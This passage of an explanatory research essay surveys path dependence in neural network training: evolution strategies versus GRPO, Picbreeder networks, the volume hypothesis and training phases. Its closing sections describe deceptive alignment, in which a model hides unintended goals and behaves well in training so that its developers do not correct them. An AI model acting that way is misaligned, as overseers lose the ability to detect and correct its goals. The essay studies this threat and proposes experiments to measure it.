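| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

The two methods reached similar accuracies but changed the weights very differently. After 100 steps on the arithmetic puzzles, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 units, while GRPO had moved them 1 unit. GRPO left 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 4% for evolution strategies. The two methods also moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions.

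Even so, Hoy and colleagues found no barrier between the finished models. They tested three evenly spaced mixtures of the two models, and accuracy stayed close to or above the straight line between the models' own accuracies. The test could have missed a narrow or shallow barrier, because it measured accuracy instead of loss and used only three mixtures, compared with 30 in the original fork experiments.

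Hoy and colleagues explain the long journey as a random walk. If the score does not depend on most of the d directions in weight space, the random changes add up to a typical distance of

α √(Td/N)

after T steps. With their values of α = 0.00075, N = 30 and d = 4 billion, this gives 87 units after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. In the simplified model that Dailey and colleagues use, each step moves at most α along the gradient on average, so 100 steps would cover no more than 0.075 units in useful directions. On this account, almost all of the movement had nothing to do with the task.

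The walk continues after the task is solved, because the update rescales the scores to the same spread at every step. The random part of each step therefore stays the same length even when all the copies score nearly the same. In the network with two hidden units, this noise would carry the weights around the circular valley, which minibatch noise could not do. Evolution strategies can thus stay in a low-loss region without committing to one solution in it.

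The random walk could also explain the missing barrier, because most of the line between the two models runs in directions that don't affect the task. Another possible explanation is that both methods started from the same pre-trained model, since briefly fine-tuned models usually share a basin whatever the method. Both explanations could be true, because pre-training may be what makes so many directions harmless. In a ResNet-20 with random weights, a far smaller disturbance led to a different basin. Running evolution strategies and gradient descent from the same random weights would show whether they still reach the same basin. This is feasible for small networks, since Dailey and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a 60,000-weight digit classifier from scratch.

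### Forgetting inside a shared basin

The extra movement can damage abilities that the training task does not test. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on the four tasks in turn and tested it on MMLU, a broad exam. Its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO.

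Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found a clearer decline in a model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on arithmetic puzzles and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With evolution strategies, puzzle accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO.

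The distance keeps growing after the gains on the task have stopped, as it would in a random walk. Hoy and colleagues also moved models in random directions, and held-out accuracy fell in much the same way as it did in the direction evolution strategies had taken. This supports the idea that drift, rather than what the model learned, causes the forgetting. If so, using four times as many copies would halve the drift, and stopping earlier would also reduce it. In the four-task sequence, training for 300 steps per task clearly reduced performance on earlier tasks, while training for 100 steps reduced it much less.

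The size of the effect is uncertain. Abdi and colleagues measured forgetting on a single test, and drift in Hoy and colleagues' runs varied a lot between seeds. The two groups also disagree on how well evolution strategies learn. Abdi and colleagues found that GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. On the arithmetic puzzles, a small Llama model reached 15.2% with evolution strategies and 37.6% with GRPO.

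### Two networks that draw the same skull

In these fine-tuning experiments, most of the network's structure already existed. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines networks whose structure had evolved from simple beginnings. The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of 15. Each picture was the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and gives its colour. NEAT mutated and combined the chosen networks to produce the next set.

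Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and converted it into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical.

Because the input is a position, the activity of every hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The hidden units of the trained network form an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network changed the height of the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. Single-weight changes in the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

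Kumar and colleagues attribute much of this to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors between about the 20th and 36th iterations, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent trained on the skull from the start and learned the two sides separately. They argue that unifying the two halves afterwards would be difficult and perhaps impossible. If they are right, early steps had a lasting effect on the network's structure that can't be seen in its output but would matter when someone tried to change the network or teach it something new.

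### What caused the difference?

The two networks differed in more than the order in which they learned. People guided one search, which had no fixed target and began with very small networks. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, by Woolley and Stanley, reports an earlier experiment that tested whether a fixed objective harms evolved networks. According to Kumar and colleagues' summary, NEAT needed many more neurons and connections when given a Picbreeder image as a target than when people had discovered the same image. The lack of a target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

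Human taste may not be essential either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaces the people in the Picbreeder procedure with AI models that can interpret images. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports that a skull evolved by AI agents changed more smoothly when disturbed than one trained by gradient descent. The agents returned to the same kinds of pictures more often than people did, but giving them a range of personalities made them explore more widely.

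The wiring also explains part of the difference. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept a Picbreeder network's sparse wiring, gave most of its remaining weights new random values, and trained it by gradient descent. Many hidden units became symmetric, though the network was less orderly than the original. Do and colleagues also got more regular hidden units from an ordinary trained network by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others and retraining the rest. These results show that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions when the network's design favours them. Early steps could still matter, because evolution produced the sparse wiring.

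A change to the loss can have a similar effect. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the original skull paper, trained one network to compress the hidden-unit activity of another. They then rewarded the other network for activity that was easy to compress. When the rewarded network learned to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, its hidden units followed the butterfly's symmetry much better than those of a network trained without the reward. They conclude that gradient descent may not need a Picbreeder-like search to find regular solutions.

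The choice of examples is another weakness. The skull, butterfly and apple are among the most striking pictures people found on Picbreeder, and Do and colleagues point out that human selection produced them. Kumar and colleagues also chose which weight changes to show, although they say these are representative and have published the full set.

The largest uncertainty is whether these findings apply to large models. Each network draws a single picture, so its training data can't show that skulls in general are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on many skulls to see whether it learns a shared rule. Their evidence from large models is indirect. For example, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used separate methods for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but its correct answers do not show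 whether it had learned one general method or just covered more cases.

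## Could the final solution be predicted without knowing the path?

The final solution could be predicted to some extent without knowing the path. On small image tasks, the functions that gradient descent finds most often are also the most common among random networks that fit the training data. The match weakens when data are scarce or mislabelled, and nobody can run the same comparison on a language model. Even a perfect match would only predict how often training reaches each solution, not which one a particular run reaches. People who worry that an AI system could learn the wrong goals in training care about this question because the answer affects when they would need to intervene.

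### Why simple functions might take up more room

Suppose we drew a network's weights at random many times and kept only the draws that fit the training data. The functions we kept most often would be those that take up the most volume in weight space. According to the volume hypothesis, functions that generalize well take up most of the volume that fits the training data, so almost any search that reaches low loss will find one. If so, we could roughly predict what training produces from the architecture and the data alone.

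A small example shows why simple functions might fill more of weight space. Take a network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden ReLU units and one output, where every weight is set at random to −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit has 11 weights, ten coming in and one going out. If a function needs a unit, all 11 weights must have the right values, which has a 1 in 3¹¹ chance, or about 1 in 177,000. If the function doesn't need the unit, only the outgoing weight has to be zero, which has a 1 in 3 chance. A function that needs two units is therefore more than 10³³ times as likely to occur as one that needs all ten, even after counting the many more orders in which ten units can appear.

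With continuous weights, a random weight is never exactly zero, so the function also has to survive small changes to the weights. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result for this case. Their learner picks uniformly among all the weight settings, within fixed limits, that fit the training data. Suppose that a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data. A large network of width W and depth D, picked in this way, then gets a new example wrong with a probability of at most about

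w d W D / n

where n is the number of training examples. (This leaves out constants and logarithms.) For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 5 and d = 3, the numerator is 150,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. The picked network can therefore generalize from far fewer examples than it has weights. A similar bound holds when some of the training labels are wrong. But the theorem is about random picking, and gradient descent might pick differently.

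### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether it does. For a function f that fits the training set S, the chance of drawing it at random is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the chance that random weights compute f, and P(S) is the chance that they fit S.

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues used SGD to train a million networks on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which can be labeled in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways. They then compared the trained networks with a million random draws. Drawing random weights until a network fit all 10,000 training images would take far too long, so they drew from a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of how infinitely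 wide networks with random weights behave.

The same few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the outcomes under both methods, and their frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The functions that both methods found covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average and the random draws 1.61%, so SGD was no more accurate here. Other optimizers, convolutional networks and a film review task gave broadly similar results.

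Mingard and colleagues point to a parallel in evolution, which tends to reach the RNA shapes that the largest number of sequences fold into, because those shapes turn up first.

The match was much weaker when 20% of the training images had random labels. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the random draws, but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The trained networks also made more than twice as many errors as the random draws. The volume picture is also hard to reconcile with the ResNets that kept a trace of the scale of their starting weights throughout training.

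A hundred images are also a coarse test of whether two networks compute the same function. Mistakes on different images were nearly independent, as they were in Jordan's 60,000 runs, so much of the agreement may arise because the same few images are difficult for both methods. The test images also resembled the training images, so the test may have missed differences that appear only on unusual inputs, as the large differences between the BERT copies did. A larger test set would be more revealing, but doubling its size roughly squares the number of runs needed.

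A match in frequencies is also compatible with early commitment. If every run settled at step 100 on one of three functions, with chances of 70%, 20% and 10% that matched their volumes, the volumes would predict the results of a thousand runs very well. But copies of a run made after step 100 would all end with the same function, and we would have to look at the run to know which.

### Guess and check

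Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran the random search itself in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). They redrew every weight of a LeNet uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network classified all its training images correctly. This is feasible only for tiny datasets, so they used two classes and between 2 and 32 training images. The network had over 10,000 weights, enough to fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. Even so, the networks found by guessing had test accuracy similar to that of networks trained with SGD.

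According to their slides on the work, Chiang and colleagues limited that comparison to networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights. Without this condition, SGD would have done much better, because most of the guessed networks had higher loss.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the success of guessing to the architecture rather than to the loss landscape itself. The result held with a different loss function, but it disappeared when the ordinary architecture was replaced with one designed to have no preference for simple functions.

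Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights in the original experiment had put SGD at a disadvantage. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network and produce such large outputs that, once it classifies every training image correctly, the loss is already tiny and the gradient is close to zero. Training then nearly stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy from these weights, about the same as the 82.8% from guessing. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while rescaling the weights made no difference to guessing.

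They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training data, and almost all of them improved. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guessing. In this setting, then, gradient descent finds the solutions that generalize best even though they fill only a small part of the low-loss volume.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains the conflicting results. They studied networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1, and measured how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. They used a random walk that becomes less likely to visit a combination the more often it has been there, and calculated the number of settings from the correction needed to even out the visits. For the basic network, the table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that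 fit all their training data with the average test accuracy from gradient descent.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's lead in accuracy shrank from about 30 points to 14 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. A deeper and a wider network mostly showed the same trend. The trend is less clear for errors. On digits, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The data therefore don't show that the two methods would eventually reach the same accuracy, and extending the experiment would take a long time, since the slowest estimate took 645 hours.

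Randomly sampling weights would practically never produce a trained language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that random starting weights would land near a trained Pythia model with 31 million weights and behave almost identically to it at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Such estimates can still be useful for comparing networks. Scherlis and Belrose found that the surrounding region of weights with similar behaviour was smaller for networks that had overfitted than for networks that generalized well.

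Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest form of the hypothesis, that training picks weights exactly as random sampling would. They favour a weaker one, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the size of its basin of attraction. For training without noise, this is true by definition, because the starting weights alone decide where the run ends. But calculating the size of a basin of attraction requires knowing which starting weights lead to it, so this version loses much of the advantage of predicting the solution without knowing the path.

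### Do networks go through the same stages?

Different training runs often develop in similar ways, which we might not expect if the path mattered a great deal. In 2020, Guy Hacohen, Leshem Choshen and Daphna Weinshall reported that image classifiers learn the examples in a dataset in much the same order, especially if they share an architecture. The Pythia runs with different seeds all learned how common each word is before learning to use context.

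Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, changed the order of the training text. They divided 300 billion tokens into fixed chunks and trained Pythia models on them in four different orders. One order was random, and the other three sorted the chunks by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs.

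They used a hidden Markov model to compare the runs. Van der Wal and colleagues had used the same method to divide the Pythia runs into five states based on simple statistics of the weights. The runs for all four orderings went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each.

This is limited evidence that order doesn't matter. Elgaar and Amiri fitted the phase model only to the smallest networks, with 14 million weights, and two networks can have similar weight statistics but behave differently. Some behaviour depended on the order. At the end of training, sorting by verb variety had raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, and sorting by word frequency had lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Sorting also changed when code, scientific abstracts and web pages appeared in training, so these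 effects may not come from the difficulty of the language.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this use of hidden Markov models in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* and found that the path can depend on the seed. They trained 40 networks on each of several tasks. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, all 40 runs passed through the same states in the same order. On modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, the runs took several routes. Some went through extra states, which Hu and colleagues call detours, and took thousands of epochs longer to generalize.

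The share of time each run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in how long modular addition took to learn. Part of this relationship is automatic, because a run that learns late has to spend the extra time in some state. For the ordinary CIFAR-100 runs, it accounted for only 9%, which could have been due to chance.

The number of routes depended more on the training setup than on the task. When Hu and colleagues removed batch normalization and the shortcut connections between layers from a ResNet-18, its training runs on CIFAR-100 followed two paths instead of one. Runs on the faster path reached the target accuracy in about 3,500 steps, while those on the slower path took about 7,300. Adding layer normalization to the modular addition network and using smaller batches removed the detours and made learning about 30 times faster.

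These forks are in the states of a statistical model, which do not correspond to basins. The 40 ordinary CIFAR-100 networks followed one path, but they almost certainly ended in different basins because they started from different random weights. The forks also predict when a run will learn the task, not which solution it will reach. A detour that ends in the same place as the direct route only delays learning. The language models that consistently applied one of two grammar rules are better evidence that chance can decide what a network learns.

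### Why alignment researchers care

For researchers who study whether AI systems will have the goals their developers intend, the finished model's behaviour in new situations matters most. Small changes to the training process can alter this behaviour significantly if path dependence is high, but hardly at all if it is low.

High path dependence would make checks partway through training more useful, because traits that had already formed would tend to last. Developers could also try to shape a model's motives early. But two companies with slightly different training recipes could end up with very different models, so one company could not easily copy another's safe recipe. With low path dependence, a late change could make an early check's findings out of date, but results would carry over better from one company to another. Developers would then have to change what training favours overall,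 for example by rewarding simpler or faster solutions.

The distinction matters especially for deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has goals its developers did not intend, but it behaves well in training because it understands that the developers would otherwise change it. Such a model and an honest one could have the same training loss, so something other than the loss must determine which one training produces.

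Evan Hubinger considered both cases in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on whether the model acquires the intended goals before it understands how its training works. Early in training, its goals match the intended ones only roughly, and gradient descent keeps correcting them because the mismatch causes mistakes. If the goals become right first, the outcome is good. If understanding comes first, a model with the wrong long-term goals may begin to behave well to protect them. It then stops making those mistakes, so gradient descent no longer corrects its goals.

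If path dependence is low, the order in which a model learns things doesn't matter, and the outcome depends on which kind of well-behaved model training favours overall. An honest model needs one particular set of goals, which may be complicated to specify. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including very simple ones, because behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them. But it needs extra computation to keep working out that good behaviour is in its interest. Hubinger concluded that deceptive alignment was likely whether path dependence was high or low.

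Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* similarly separates arguments about the path from arguments about the finished model. One path argument is that it may be easier for gradient descent to turn a slightly wrong goal into one that motivates deception than to correct it. The main argument about the finished model is that many possible goals would lead a model to deceive and relatively few would not, so without further evidence we should take deception seriously. Carlsmith also gave reasons for doubt, including the extra reasoning that deception requires and the chance that training gets the goals right first. He put the probability of such deception at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed models trained with standard methods.

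Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same counting argument would imply that neural networks never generalize, because among the functions that fit a training set, those that fail on new examples vastly outnumber those that succeed. Hubinger answered that one should count the ways to implement each function rather than the functions themselves, which gives simple functions more weight.

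In the odd-and-even digit experiment, more than half of all possible labellings of the 100 test images have between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10²⁵ has three or fewer. The networks averaged about two errors, so counting functions would have predicted the result very badly, while volume predicted it well. This weakens the simplest version of the counting argument but doesn't settle what would happen with goals. Nobody has measured how much volume honest and deceptive models occupy, and Peleg and Hein's results show that gradient descent can favour solutions with little volume.

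Other critics accept the idea of a race but expect a better result. During pre-training, language models learn a lot about what people want, before later training gives them anything like long-term goals. By then, the intended goals may be easy for training to find.

### Would an early basin mean early goals?

A model's goals could change a good deal without its leaving its basin, so evidence that a network commits to a basin early doesn't show that its goals are fixed early. Fine-tuned models usually stay in the basin of the model they started from, yet fine-tuning can teach them different tasks and change how they respond to people. Even among the BERT copies, most of the variation in how they handled unusual sentences was between models in the same group.

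The timing is also a problem. A ResNet-20 commits to its basin while it still misclassifies a quarter of its test images. If a language model commits at a similarly early stage, it may not yet have a concept of being trained, in which case it could not have a goal that depends on that concept. The early commitment might still affect which goals form later, but we can't tell whether it does from a low loss barrier between two copies.

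A fork experiment could test this directly by measuring a trait instead of a barrier. Suppose T is a score for the trait, such as how often a model lies in situations unlike its training. Researchers would fork several runs with different seeds at step k, with many copies of each, and compute

R(k) = (variance between the runs' average scores) / (total variance of T)

where each run's average is over its own copies. If R(k) is near 0, noise after step k still decides the trait. If it is near 1, the trait was settled by then, at least as far as ordinary noise is concerned. Plotting R(k) alongside the loss barrier would show whether the trait and the basin become fixed at the same time. If all the copies of all the runs had the same score, there would be no variance to divide, which would be evidence of low path dependence for that trait.

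Such a test would be feasible for small models, but it would have to include fine-tuning, because developers shape much of a model's behavior at that stage. A high R(k) would also not show whether deliberate training could still remove the trait, because ordinary noise doesn't target the model's goals the way a developer who found a bad one would.
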